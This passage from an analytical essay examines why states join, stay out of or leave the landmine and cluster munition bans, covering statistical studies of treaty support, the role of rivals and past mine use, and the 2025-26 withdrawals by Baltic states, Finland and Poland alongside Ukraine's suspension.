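Most states along NATO's eastern and south-eastern border joined the Mine Ban Treaty but have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These are Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. Their location therefore does not explain why they accepted one ban and refused the other.

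Greece, Poland, Romania and Türkiye gave up landmines but stayed outside the cluster munition ban, and military use is a more likely reason than domestic production. Artillery and rockets use submunitions to hit troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, and an army that expects to face large armoured formations may think it has no good substitute. Handicap International lists all four among 18 countries that still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, but they had made landmines too. Finland stayed out of the cluster convention while it was preparing to give up its mines, which probably made cluster munitions more valuable to it, much as limits on battleships made submarines more valuable to France in 1922.

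Cluster munitions do less than mines to offset a stronger enemy's advantage, because they need howitzers, rocket launchers or aircraft to deliver them, and a poor army has few of those. Cuba's choices fit that distinction. It abstains every year on the landmine resolution but has been a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions since 2016. Mines on its beaches would help Cuba against an American landing much more than cluster shells that its artillery might never get to fire.

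Other choices on cluster munitions have little to do with weakness. Brazil has no stronger rival and gave up landmines, but it is one of the 18 listed producers of cluster munitions. Laos has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but belongs to the cluster convention, probably because millions of American submunitions remain in its soil. Norway led the campaign for the cluster ban even though it borders Russia. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's resolution supporting the convention, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

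### Producers and threatened states

All 18 cluster munition producers are outside the convention, which is almost true by definition because parties may not produce the weapon. A fairer comparison counts states that have ever made a weapon, including before its ban. For landmines, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines names 36 such states inside the treaty in 2025 and 16 outside. About 31 per cent of states that had ever made mines were outside, compared with about 10 per cent of those that never had.

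Holding a stockpile seems to have mattered less to whether states joined. Ninety-four parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million landmines, and 42 parties to the cluster munition convention have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions.

Some states have both made mines and faced a stronger rival, so the two explanations need separating. Fourteen parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, and surely others, also have a live dispute with a better-armed state or have fought one since 1990: Argentina, Belize, Bhutan, Cambodia, Cyprus, Eritrea, Greece, Guyana, Japan, Lebanon, Moldova, Palestine, the Philippines and Ukraine. Adding the nine outsiders gives 23 states that are weaker than a rival. Ten of the 23 had made their own mines, and seven of those ten are outside the treaty. Of the 13 that had not, only Georgia and Syria are outside, though it is unclear whether Syria ever made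 any.

States that were threatened but had no mine industry therefore hardly ever stayed out, while states with both usually did. One possible explanation is that mine manufacturers, and the officials and officers attached to them, resist a ban for their own reasons, as the Defense Agency did in Tokyo. Another is that the governments that most needed mines built the factories, in which case production is a better measure of V than having an enemy. There are too few cases to choose between these explanations.

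### Other reasons for staying out

Great-power interests explain the absence of three of the 30 states that never joined, or four if India counts as a great power. They may also indirectly explain why some others stayed out, since a small state can cite American or Russian absence as a reason not to join.

Outside South Korea, alliance with the United States explains very little about which states stayed out of the landmine ban. In 2025 every NATO member except the United States was a party. Micronesia, which stayed out, depends on the United States for its defence, but Palau and the Marshall Islands have the same arrangement and joined.

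In 2025, 22 of the 31 states outside the landmine ban had anti-personnel mines in the ground, while only 32 of its 166 parties still had clearance deadlines to meet. This difference more likely reflects the outsiders' wars than their fear of clearance costs. A government might reasonably fear the treaty's ten-year limit on clearance, but the limit has been flexible in practice, and 26 of those 32 parties have been clearing mines for twenty years or more. Members can also ask for help, and in 2024, 40 donors gave $689.9 million to 47 affected states and two other areas. The cost of replacing mines as weapons is a separate concern, which Japan and Finland both made part of their terms for joining.

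Regional politics clearly plays some role. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) lists nine states in the Middle East and North Africa that remain outside the treaty, nearly half the region. Before the recent withdrawals, the seven states outside it in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia were all former Soviet republics. Some of these governments may be following their neighbours, though they often fear those same neighbours.

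Inattention is probably the best remaining explanation for Micronesia and perhaps for Mongolia. No state acceded to the landmine ban between December 2017 and June 2025, when Tonga did, and it seems unlikely that every government still outside it spent those years weighing the value of mines. In Myanmar and Libya, the likely reason is that armies have been fighting rebels or each other. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began its reports in 1999. An army that mines the villages around a weaker opponent is not using mines to make up for its own weakness.

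### Whether the rival has joined

The membership lists support the claim most clearly when rivals' decisions are included. All nine states that stayed outside and are clearly weaker than a rival have a rival that also stayed outside: China for India and Vietnam, India for Pakistan, Russia for Georgia, Azerbaijan for Armenia, the United States for Cuba, South Korea for North Korea, and Israel for Syria and Iran. Of the 14 weaker states that joined, seven have a rival that also joined. Those rivals are Britain, Guatemala, Thailand, Ethiopia, Venezuela and Türkiye, which is the rival of both Greece and Cyprus.

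On this count, the weaker side was always in the treaty when the stronger side was, and in seven of 16 cases when the stronger side was not. Morocco may be an exception, since its better-funded rival Algeria is a party. Greece and Türkiye deposited their ratifications on the same day in 2003, a strong sign that each was waiting for the other. This is what the inequality predicts if states care about q.

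The seven that joined despite having a rival that stayed outside are Bhutan, Japan, Lebanon, Moldova, Palestine, the Philippines and Ukraine. Lebanon fits the claim least well. It acceded on 1 May 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon* page, and Human Rights Watch notes that it did so during a crisis. Israel, its far stronger rival, remains outside. Rizkallah presents the decision as turning long-standing practice into a legal commitment, after decades of clearing mines from Lebanese land. If the Lebanese army had already stopped relying on mines, V was small, and a modest gain in reputation and aid would have been enough to justify joining.

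For other members, the date of joining matters more. Ukraine ratified the landmine ban in 2005, nine years before Russia seized Crimea, so counting it as a threatened state that accepted a ban overlooks how much smaller the threat was then. A list of members combines choices made over 28 years without accounting for when each was made. It can show that weaker states with an outside rival were most likely to refuse, but not whether they would have joined at a less threatening time.

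## What do statistical studies of treaty support show?

Survival analysis takes into account when each state joined a treaty. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment, and political scientists use it to study how long states take to join a treaty. They follow each state from the day the treaty opens and examine, for each year, why some of the remaining states joined and others didn't. A state that never joins stays in the data to the end as not having joined yet. The analysis can use each state's circumstances in each year, so Ukraine would count as fairly safe when it joined the landmine ban.

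The date of a membership list affects how much a threat seems to matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safe state has a 10 per cent chance of joining a treaty in any year and a threatened state has a 5 per cent chance. After ten years, about 65 per cent of the safe states and 40 per cent of the threatened ones will have joined. After thirty years, the figures are about 96 and 79 per cent. A list from the thirtieth year would make the threat look like a minor influence, although it halved the chance of joining every year.

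### Who joins, and how soon

In *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, Karlas (2023) applied survival analysis to the CCW, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Most earlier research credited these treaties to campaigners and sympathetic governments who changed world opinion of the weapons. Karlas thought this could explain why the treaties exist but not why some states joined quickly and others never did, since the same campaign had reached all of them.

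Karlas argues that democracies, and states in regions where many others have ratified, tend to join, while an insecure environment prevents or delays joining. The strength of these influences depends on how much security a treaty requires its members to give up. That sacrifice cannot fully explain membership, though. The CCW requires much less of a government than the landmine ban and is 17 years older, yet Karlas counted 125 parties to the CCW and 164 to the landmine ban.

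The part about insecurity supports the relative version of the claim. But "prevents or delays" combines two outcomes, and a government that joins ten years late has not resisted in the same way as one that never joins. The regional pattern also has more than one possible explanation. Governments may copy their neighbours or want their approval. They may also feel safer giving up a weapon once their neighbours have, because a state's most likely enemy is usually nearby. Greece and Türkiye ratified the landmine ban on the same day, which could illustrate either motive.

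An older study, Bae's 2003 master's thesis *Security and Human Rights in Conflict*, comes closer to testing whether a weapon's low price matters. Bae asked why 136 states had signed the landmine ban by the time it took effect in March 1999 and 56 had not. Bae calls mines a "poor man's weapon". One costs as little as three dollars, and wounding a soldier slows an army down more than killing him because others have to carry and treat him. Rich countries can buy substitutes, so Bae expected security worries to matter more in poor countries' decisions about signing.

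To test this, Bae used an interactive model, in which the effect of a security concern could vary with income per head. Bae found that worries about self-defence, borders and security outside a country's own territory all made states less likely to accept the ban, and that developing countries gave more weight to self-defence and borders than developed ones did. Concern for human rights was neither necessary nor sufficient for joining. Bae concluded that agreements between pairs of hostile states would bring in more members by reducing the fear that kept them out.

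Of all the studies, this one gives the most support to the idea that cheap weapons matter most to states that cannot afford alternatives. A serious limitation is that the states it counts as holdouts were often delaying rather than refusing. Only 30 states have never joined the treaty, so nearly half of Bae's 56 holdouts must have accepted it after 1999. Income per head is also a rough guide to military weakness. Saudi Arabia is rich and stayed out, and a poor country with no enemies has no use for even cheap mines.

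### What votes measure

Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, measured support by states' votes in the UN General Assembly rather than by when they joined treaties. A state joins a treaty once, on a date that depends on much besides its government's opinion, while votes are available for every member in every year. According to Risse's dissertation, Risse and a student assistant read all 1,178 arms control resolutions that the Assembly adopted in its sessions from 1994–95 to 2016–17, and judged whether each one would strengthen or weaken limits on weapons.

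A state that votes for a resolution strengthening arms control scores 1, one that abstains scores 0.5, and one that votes against scores 0. If such a resolution contains a passage that might put off even a supporter, an abstention still scores 1 and a vote against scores 0.5. For resolutions that weaken controls, for instance by calling for looser export rules, a vote in favour scores 0. Risse excluded about one resolution in ten because they were mainly about other subjects. The average score was high, at 0.939, because the Assembly adopts many resolutions without opposition. Japan had the highest average, 0.980, and the United States the lowest, 0.808.

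Risse then compared states that had a rival with states that had none. Two countries counted as rivals if they treated war with each other as a real possibility and prepared for it. The comparison used 135,868 votes by 169 countries and controlled for democracy, wealth, alliances, region and several other factors. Having a rival lowered a state's score by 0.0009, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Risse counted actual military disputes instead of rivalries, the estimate was an increase of 0.0004.

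An estimate close to zero can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too thin to reveal one. To tell these apart, Risse set the smallest effect worth caring about at a drop of 0.005 in a state's score. The score falls by that much if the state moves one step, from yes to abstain or from abstain to no, on one resolution in every hundred. This change is modest but enough to lower a country's rank by five or six places. The plausible range was −0.004 to 0.002 for rivalries and −0.002 to 0.002 for disputes. Neither range includes a drop of 0.005, so any real effect is probably smaller than one step in a hundred votes.

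This is strong evidence against the arms control paradox, Gray's argument that threatened states always reject limits. Risse leaves open whether the effect is missing because threats have nothing to do with support for arms control or because they increase its drawbacks and benefits by about the same amount.

Risse's measure of rivalry may miss an effect among weaker states because it doesn't record which side is stronger. India and Pakistan, for example, both count simply as states with a rival. If weaker rivals opposed limits and stronger ones favoured them, the average effect of rivalry could still be near zero. Combining resolutions on different weapons may also hide differences in how states vote. More than a third of the resolutions concerned nuclear weapons, and only about a sixth concerned conventional ones. A government without nuclear weapons could vote to abolish them and still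 want to keep its mines.

### Do small states support limits less?

Risse's voting data also bear on the absolute version of the claim. The dissertation separately analyses the resolutions on conventional weapons, controlling for a standard index of national capabilities that combines population, industry and armed forces. Risse found that states with more capabilities gave conventional arms control significantly less support. If the index is on the usual logarithmic scale, a state with a hundred times the capabilities of another would score about 0.023 lower, other things being equal, a difference of nearly five steps in a hundred votes. Risse left the United States out of this analysis, so American votes do not explain the pattern. Income per head made no difference.

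Risse also cites a 2010 survey in which Asif Efrat asked officials from 118 countries about restricting the trade in small arms. Officials from richer and arms-producing countries were less supportive of restrictions. Efrat attributed this to poorer countries wanting help because they could not stop the flow of guns on their own. This evidence mildly suggests that absolute weakness makes a government less hostile to limits on conventional weapons.

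### Rivals who write the rules

Averaging over all rivals would hide any effect of who the rival is. In another paper in the dissertation, Risse therefore separated rivalries with a major power (China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain or the United States) from the rest. A state outside that list scored 0.010 lower if it had a major-power rival, or about two steps in a hundred votes. Major powers that were rivals of each other showed no clear change.

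The table converts this estimate and some others from the dissertation into votes. The first row comes from the analysis of all rivalries and the other four from the analysis of major-power rivalries.

| Feature of the state | Change in score | Steps per 100 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Has any rival | −0.001 | 0.2 |
| Has a major power as a rival and is not one itself | −0.010 | 2 |
| Belongs to NATO | −0.014 | 3 |
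| Has nuclear weapons | −0.069 | 14 |
| Is at the top of the democracy scale rather than the bottom | +0.012 | 2 |

The effect of having a major-power rival is statistically reliable but small. The estimate for states outside the list stayed negative and significant in every alternative version that Risse tried. NATO membership lowered a state's score slightly more than having such a rival did, and having nuclear weapons lowered it about seven times as much.

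Risse's explanation is that major powers can shape a treaty so that it restrains others more than themselves. A small state can hope that a treaty will bind an ordinary rival as well as itself, but if the rival is a major power, the small state gives up weapons and gets little in return. Risse's example is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The United States was the largest exporter, and other governments met many of its demands to keep its support. North Korea and Iran, both American rivals, opposed the treaty, and the North Korean delegate complained of "no balance between the interests of exporters and those of importers".

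Risse tested the explanation on major powers. If they can write the rules, they should support arms control more when they have a weaker rival to restrain. Risse found that they did, by about seven steps per hundred votes. This fits the theory well, but the sample includes only seven major powers, so the result may reflect the habits of one or two of them, and Risse warns against reading much into it.

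The obvious alternative explanation is fear, since a major power is a more dangerous enemy than most and its rivals may want to keep every weapon they have. Risse replies that if fear were the reason, nuclear-armed rivals should have an even larger effect, but they had a smaller one. That reply is only partly convincing, because a government may worry more about an army that could invade it than about a nuclear arsenal that nobody is likely to use. In the landmine ban negotiations, the United States failed to get the amendments it wanted, so no major power wrote that treaty for its own benefit. Cuba, Georgia and Vietnam, each with a major power as a rival, stayed out anyway. Fear seems to explain their choice a little better than unfair terms do, though a rival can also escape a treaty by refusing to sign it.

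Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises the journal version of this paper, which reaches the same conclusion for the same reason. Both explanations support the relative version of the claim over the absolute one, but they imply different remedies. A fairer text would help if the text is the problem, but if the problem is fear, only a less threatening rival would help.

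### Governments fighting rebels

A government can be weaker than its neighbours but stronger than the rebels it fights at home. Mines and small arms help rebels for the same reasons they help small states, so a government facing an insurgency might want to restrict them. Risse (2025), in the dissertation *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, found that governments in civil wars support limits on conventional weapons somewhat more than other governments do. The difference was 0.008, or about three steps over the 193 conventional-weapons resolutions.

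The evidence is more mixed than that figure suggests. As Risse had expected, civil war made no difference to votes on other kinds of weapons. But in the Middle East, governments in civil wars were less supportive of limits on conventional weapons. In the dissertation's two papers on rivalry, which cover all kinds of weapons, internal conflict is a control variable and slightly lowers support.

Risse also read 446 speeches on conventional weapons by governments that were fighting civil wars. In 122 of them, the speaker referred to the war. In 116 of those, the speaker mentioned a benefit of arms control, such as keeping weapons from rebels or protecting civilians, and in 29 the speaker mentioned a cost. Sri Lanka's delegate, for example, complained that a halt to mine exports had "cut off the supplies to Government forces". Russia rejected a landmine ban partly because it had no affordable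 substitute for use against armed groups. These speeches are a poor guide to how common a motive is, since governments choose whether to speak and what to admit. India gave 73 of the 446, and eight governments with civil wars gave none.

Risse has explained the result in two ways. In the dissertation, Risse argues that arms control restrains governments more than rebels, but that governments support it anyway because fewer weapons mean shorter wars and less damage. In the published article, Risse argues that governments support conventional limits because they design them to restrain mainly the rebels. If the second explanation is right, a government's support for controls on smuggled rifles does not show that it would accept a ban on a whole type of weapon, such as mines, that it holds itself.

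### Past use and the selection problem

Past use of a weapon is a better sign than rivalry that a government values it. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2018) studied whether governments that had used mines were less likely to join the landmine ban, and whether their opponents' behaviour changed this. Armed groups cannot join treaties, but since 2000 a charity called Geneva Call has invited them to sign a "deed of commitment" that bans mines on terms similar to the treaty's and allows inspections. By the end of 2014, 50 groups had signed.

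The study began with a model in which a government and an armed group each decide whether to give up mines. A government that gives them up loses w on the battlefield. It gains r in reputation if it signs first and nothing if it signs after the group. If the group signs and the government refuses, the government loses 2r because it looks worse than the group. Suppose r is 2 and w is 3. A government that intends to comply will not sign first, since it would gain 2 and lose 3. Once the group has signed, the government would lose 4 by refusing and 3 by signing, so it signs. If w were more than 4, it would never sign.

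They then examined about twenty conflict-affected countries where Geneva Call had worked between 2000 and 2009. Governments that had used mines since 1997 had about one-third the odds of joining the treaty that other governments had. That estimate is only just significant by a lenient test, but the effect of past use is clear in a fuller model that considers both sides' decisions together. This fits the inequality, in which a government that finds a weapon valuable is harder to win over.

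Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* highlights a further finding that past use stopped making a difference once an armed group had signed, and suggests that the group's promise may calm a government's fear of losing a military advantage. If so, an opponent's restraint can lead a reluctant government to give up a useful weapon. But the estimate rests on eight observations, and only Iraq and Sudan had joined after an armed group on their territory did. The margin of error is so wide that the effect of past use might have vanished or grown several times larger. Gleditsch and colleagues advise caution.

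Their work is more useful for understanding the selection problem. States that don't need a weapon are the most likely to ban it, so treaty members would behave differently from non-members even if the treaty had no influence. In a simple comparison, governments that had signed the landmine ban were significantly less likely to use mines. When the researchers accounted for governments that didn't use mines being more likely to sign, the effect was no longer significant, and they concluded that signing by itself had made no notable difference.

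That conclusion is a little too firm. The estimated effect of signing fell only from −0.647 to −0.547, while the margin of error nearly doubled. The data are consistent with the treaty having no effect, but also with it working about as well as the simple comparison implied. Risse's check on whether a null result is real would not have ruled out a substantial effect here. The measure of use also includes home-made bombs that a soldier sets off by remote control, which the treaty does not prohibit.

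Gleditsch and colleagues cite a stronger form of the argument from Daniel Drezner, who wrote in 2005 that most signatories had no mines in stock when they ratified. But 94 parties, more than half the membership, have since destroyed stockpiles, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. Some of those stocks may have been small or obsolete, though, and a government loses little by destroying mines it doesn't plan to lay.

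The many weak states in the mine ban provide less evidence against the claim than their number suggests, because states that did not rely on mines gave up little by joining. Malawi's membership, for example, does not show whether a threatened state would give up a weapon it relied on. Japan and Finland are more informative, because their governments had planned to use mines and joined anyway. Even if past users of mines are less likely to join, that does not show that weakness leads states to resist bans, because Russia and the United States have also used mines and value them without needing to make up for a lack of other weapons.

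Armed groups provide a closer test of the equalizing motive, since they are nearly always the weaker side. Gleditsch and colleagues expected mines to matter most to small groups and to groups with territory to defend. As expected, groups that held territory were less likely to sign the deed of commitment, and large groups were more likely to. But groups that held territory also used mines less often than others, and large groups used them more, which is the reverse of the expected pattern. Perhaps small groups could not get enough mines, or perhaps size and territory are poor measures of how much a group needs them.

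### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures a weapon's equalizing value. Karlas uses insecurity, Risse uses rivalry and civil war, and Gleditsch and colleagues use past mining. Bae comes closest by letting the effect of a threat depend on income, but this does not account for what the rival has. A direct test would need to estimate, for each state and weapon, how the weapon would perform against the most likely enemy and what the next best legal alternative would cost. Armies make such estimates but rarely publish them.

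The studies also disagree about threats. Karlas and Bae link insecurity with staying out of treaties, while Risse finds that having rivals in general makes no difference to how states vote. Both results may be right, because a vote commits a government to much less than ratification does. In 1996 Japan co-sponsored a resolution for a landmine ban while budgeting for new mines, and Risse's scoring counts a vote for a resolution like that as full support. Threatened governments may endorse limits in principle and urge them on others, but stay out of a treaty that would ban weapons they use. Risse argues that low-stakes votes are more sincere because governments have less reason to vote strategically. That may be so, but a government can sincerely want fewer weapons in the world and still want to keep its own. A vote for limits on autonomous weapons will therefore not show by itself that a government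 would give up its own.

Risse analysed more than 135,000 votes, a number that can make the results look more precise than they are. The votes came from 169 countries, and whether a country has a rival changes slowly if at all, so most of the information comes from comparing one country with another. Countries with dangerous neighbours differ from safe ones in many ways that no list of controls can capture. Risse also used models that compare each country only with itself over time, and these largely confirmed the results. Even so, an effect of two votes in a hundred is small enough that an overlooked difference between countries might account for it.

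The evidence on democracy is also mixed. Karlas and Risse both associate democracy with support for limits. Peace Research Center Prague reports that Risse later found that democracies back conventional arms control whoever proposes it. Among the war-affected countries that Gleditsch and colleagues studied, democracies were no more likely than other countries to sign the landmine ban and were more likely to use mines. Democratic institutions may encourage a government to accept a ban mainly when it isn't fighting.

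All these studies cover how governments decide to join treaties or what they vote for, rather than whether they leave. Gleditsch and colleagues wanted to estimate separately what keeps a government in the landmine ban after it joins, but could not because no government had left by 2009.

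## Why did states bordering Russia leave the landmine ban?

No government left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 26 years. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five states that have left the treaty border Russia, though Lithuania and Poland touch only Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic coast. Russia has fourteen land neighbours, and six of them never joined: Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and North Korea. Of the eight that did, five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended its membership. Only Norway and Belarus remain members without dispute.

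### The sequence

Before Lithuania left the landmine ban, its parliament voted on 18 July 2024 to quit the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024), Defence Minister Laurynas Kasčiūnas had argued that it would be "very wrong" for a country preparing its defence to announce what it would not use. Lithuania said in its withdrawal notice that it had never made, stored or used cluster munitions, so leaving the treaty gave it no weapon it could use immediately.

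In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine ban, and Finland soon followed. The dates below come from the notices that governments sent to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The UN published the notices under the states' names: *Lithuania* (2024) for cluster munitions, and *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland*, *Poland* and *Ukraine* (all 2025) for landmines.

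| State | Treaty | Joined | Sent notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
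| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Landmines | 2005 | 18 July 2025, "suspending" from 17 July | Still bound, according to the other parties |

### Why a government has to leave early

Article 20 of both treaties sets the same rule for leaving. A departing government must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. Its exit takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the country is fighting a war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends.

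A state can't leave the landmine ban in time if it waits until it is invaded. Suppose that leaving would do 1 unit of harm to a state's reputation and that having mines in a war would bring it 10 units of benefit. If it could leave on the first day of fighting, it would have no reason to leave sooner. Since it can't, leaving in peacetime is worthwhile once the government puts the chance of war above 10 per cent. The rule against leaving during a war is meant to protect civilians when mines do the most damage, but it also gives a member that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. It is hard to see how the drafters could have avoided this, because a ban that lapsed whenever a member was invaded would be worth very little.

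The exits are accordingly weak evidence that the five governments plan to lay mines soon. They may only want to be allowed to.

### Ukraine's suspension

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and has been in conflict with Ukraine ever since, so Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention would have postponed any Ukrainian withdrawal indefinitely. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy nevertheless signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025. Parliament then chose to suspend Ukraine's participation instead, with 299 deputies in favour. Bereziuk reported in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that the suspension is to last until Russia's aggression has completely stopped. *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, calls Ukraine the first state to refuse the treaty's obligations during an ongoing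 war.

Ukraine's notice to the UN cites only the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, and gives no other reason. The reasoning is in a draft law, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2025) examine in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"*. Article 62 of the convention lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argues that it joined the landmine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that it could not have foreseen a war with Russia.

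Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic reply that the ban applies "under any circumstances", a phrase its drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that Ukraine knew when it joined that it might one day be at war. They add that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention does not cover the outbreak of war, because Article 73 leaves that subject outside the convention. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* notes that the landmine treaty has no suspension clause, so Ukraine needs a basis in general treaty law.

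Article 73 of the Vienna Convention is a much weaker objection to Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban than Article 20 of the ban itself. If the Vienna Convention does not deal with the effect of war on treaties, it neither permits nor forbids the suspension. Article 20 prevents a state at war from withdrawing until the war is over, and a suspension lasting the whole war would release Ukraine from the ban during the very period when Article 20 keeps it bound.

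Ukraine's complaint about fairness is stronger than its legal argument. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had given Russia an "asymmetric advantage" and restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). Nobody disputes that Russia has used mines on a huge scale, and it never accepted the ban, whether or not Ukraine is complying with it.

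### What the governments argued

Lithuania made the fullest military case. In its landmine notice, it argued that anti-personnel mines, together with other mines and weapons, would restrict an invader's movement and reinforce lines of physical barriers. It also expected them to frighten and exhaust enemy soldiers. Estonia was more cautious and wrote of an "assumption" that mines could have a considerable role. Finland wanted to be ready for a long, large-scale war. Latvia claimed that no alternative could replace what mines add to its defences, which implies that V is high. It offered no evidence, but an army would be unlikely to publish any.

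Poland objected that hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry" created by Polish restraint, but it wrote almost nothing about how it would use mines. At an earlier treaty meeting, it had told the other members that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski came closer to a military reason when he said, as Polskie Radio reported, that minefields can slow an enemy or keep it out of certain areas.

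Russia was already outside the landmine ban when each of the five states joined, so the chance that the treaty would restrain it was close to zero from the start. In its notice of withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention, Lithuania admitted that it had signed in 2008 hoping the rest of the region would follow, which had not happened. Belarus, which Poland also named as a threat, does belong to the landmine ban. After 2022, landmines became more valuable to the five states because invasion had become easier to imagine.

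In their notices of withdrawal from the landmine ban, the five governments refer to threat and flexibility, but not to a long border, a small army or the need to hold out until allies arrive. One would expect those arguments if mines appeal to weaker states as equalizers. Finland has a very long frontier to watch, and the Baltic armies are small and would depend on reinforcements from other NATO countries. A minefield needs far fewer soldiers than a trench line, so it helps most where soldiers are scarce. The five governments probably did reason this way, and may have preferred not to reveal publicly how thinly they would hold the border, but the equalizing motive is an inference because none of them stated it in their notices.

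### What mines did in Ukraine

In June 2023 Ukraine sent newly trained brigades with Western tanks against Russian lines in the Zaporizhzhia region, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov. Russian troops had spent months laying deep minefields there. When a mine disabled the lead vehicle in a cleared lane, the vehicles behind it stopped, and Russian artillery, drones and helicopters attacked the stalled column. The Ukrainians switched to advancing in small groups on foot, with engineers clearing mines by hand. By autumn they had covered only a small part of the distance to the sea.

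The failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive is good evidence that minefields can stop a modern army if other weapons cover them, but poorer evidence about anti-personnel mines. Anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows, did much of the damage to vehicles. Anti-personnel mines made it dangerous for engineers and infantry to clear a path on foot, but nobody can tell from the outcome how much longer that delayed the Ukrainians. The offensive also failed because Ukraine lacked air cover. And the mines were helping Russia, the stronger country, keep land it had taken. Mines favour the defender, so they help a weaker state mainly when it is under attack.

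Later fighting in Ukraine provides a better argument for anti-personnel mines. Drones have made it so dangerous to move in vehicles that Russia often attacks with a few soldiers on foot or on motorcycles. A person on foot generally won't set off an anti-tank mine. Some military analysts thought that leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). The change in tactics may also explain why Finland wanted mines back in 2025, although its Defence Forces had said in June 2022 that they did not consider them critical.

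But the drones that forced Russian soldiers out of their vehicles can also hunt them on foot, so they may be the best legal substitute for mines. Unlike a mine, a drone needs a trained operator and a charged battery, and bad weather or jamming can ground it. A mine can lie in a field for years, which is also why campaigners oppose it. A drone operator, however, can see that the target is a farmer and call off the attack. How far drones can replace mines is probably the most important open question about V. It also matters for limits on autonomous weapons, because a treaty restricting drones that find their own targets would make mines more valuable to the same governments.

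Campaigners reject the military case altogether. *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty*, by the charity Humanity & Inclusion (also known as Handicap International), claims that many reports show anti-personnel mines no longer work in modern warfare, and that civilians make up over 84 per cent of victims. The casualty figure does not support the claim about military use. If a company of soldiers spends a day going around a minefield, the mines have worked without hurting anyone, and only the villagers who step on them years later will appear in the statistics.

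### Civilian harm

The humanitarian objection to landmines applies whether or not they work. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). In Ukraine, landmines caused 580 recorded casualties in 2023, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) estimates that almost a quarter of the country may be contaminated with mines and unexploded ordnance.

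The departing governments say they would lay mines more carefully than Russia does. Lithuania promised fences, warning signs, monitoring by soldiers, records of every mined area, and clearance as soon as the fighting stopped. It also remains bound by the CCW's 1996 rules on mines, so it has in effect exchanged a ban for restrictions. The two-tier proposals for autonomous weapons make a similar distinction, banning some weapons and restricting others.

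These promises are credible for a minefield in peacetime, but much less so in a war where the front moves, shells knock down the fences and the army that kept the records retreats. The governments would be laying mines for that kind of war, so the objection has force. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service, carried criticism that the five countries had held little public discussion of how and where their armies would use mines, and that the harm to civilians would far outweigh any marginal military advantage. MAG, a charity that clears mines, opposed the five countries' decision but called their fears legitimate.

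The mines would mostly endanger citizens of the states leaving the ban. This gives their governments some reason to be careful and makes their choice look less selfish than Russia's.

### From notices to factories

Finland finished destroying its million mines in August 2015 and had only 15,851 left, kept for training, as of 2021, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that leaving would allow planning to begin. By October 2026, Finland planned to acquire a million mines (Overton 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*), about as many as it had destroyed.

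Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania intended to begin producing anti-personnel mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. Officials from the two countries had told Reuters that they meant to supply Ukraine as well as themselves, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. If the other parties are right that the treaty still binds Ukraine, Ukraine would break it by accepting the mines.

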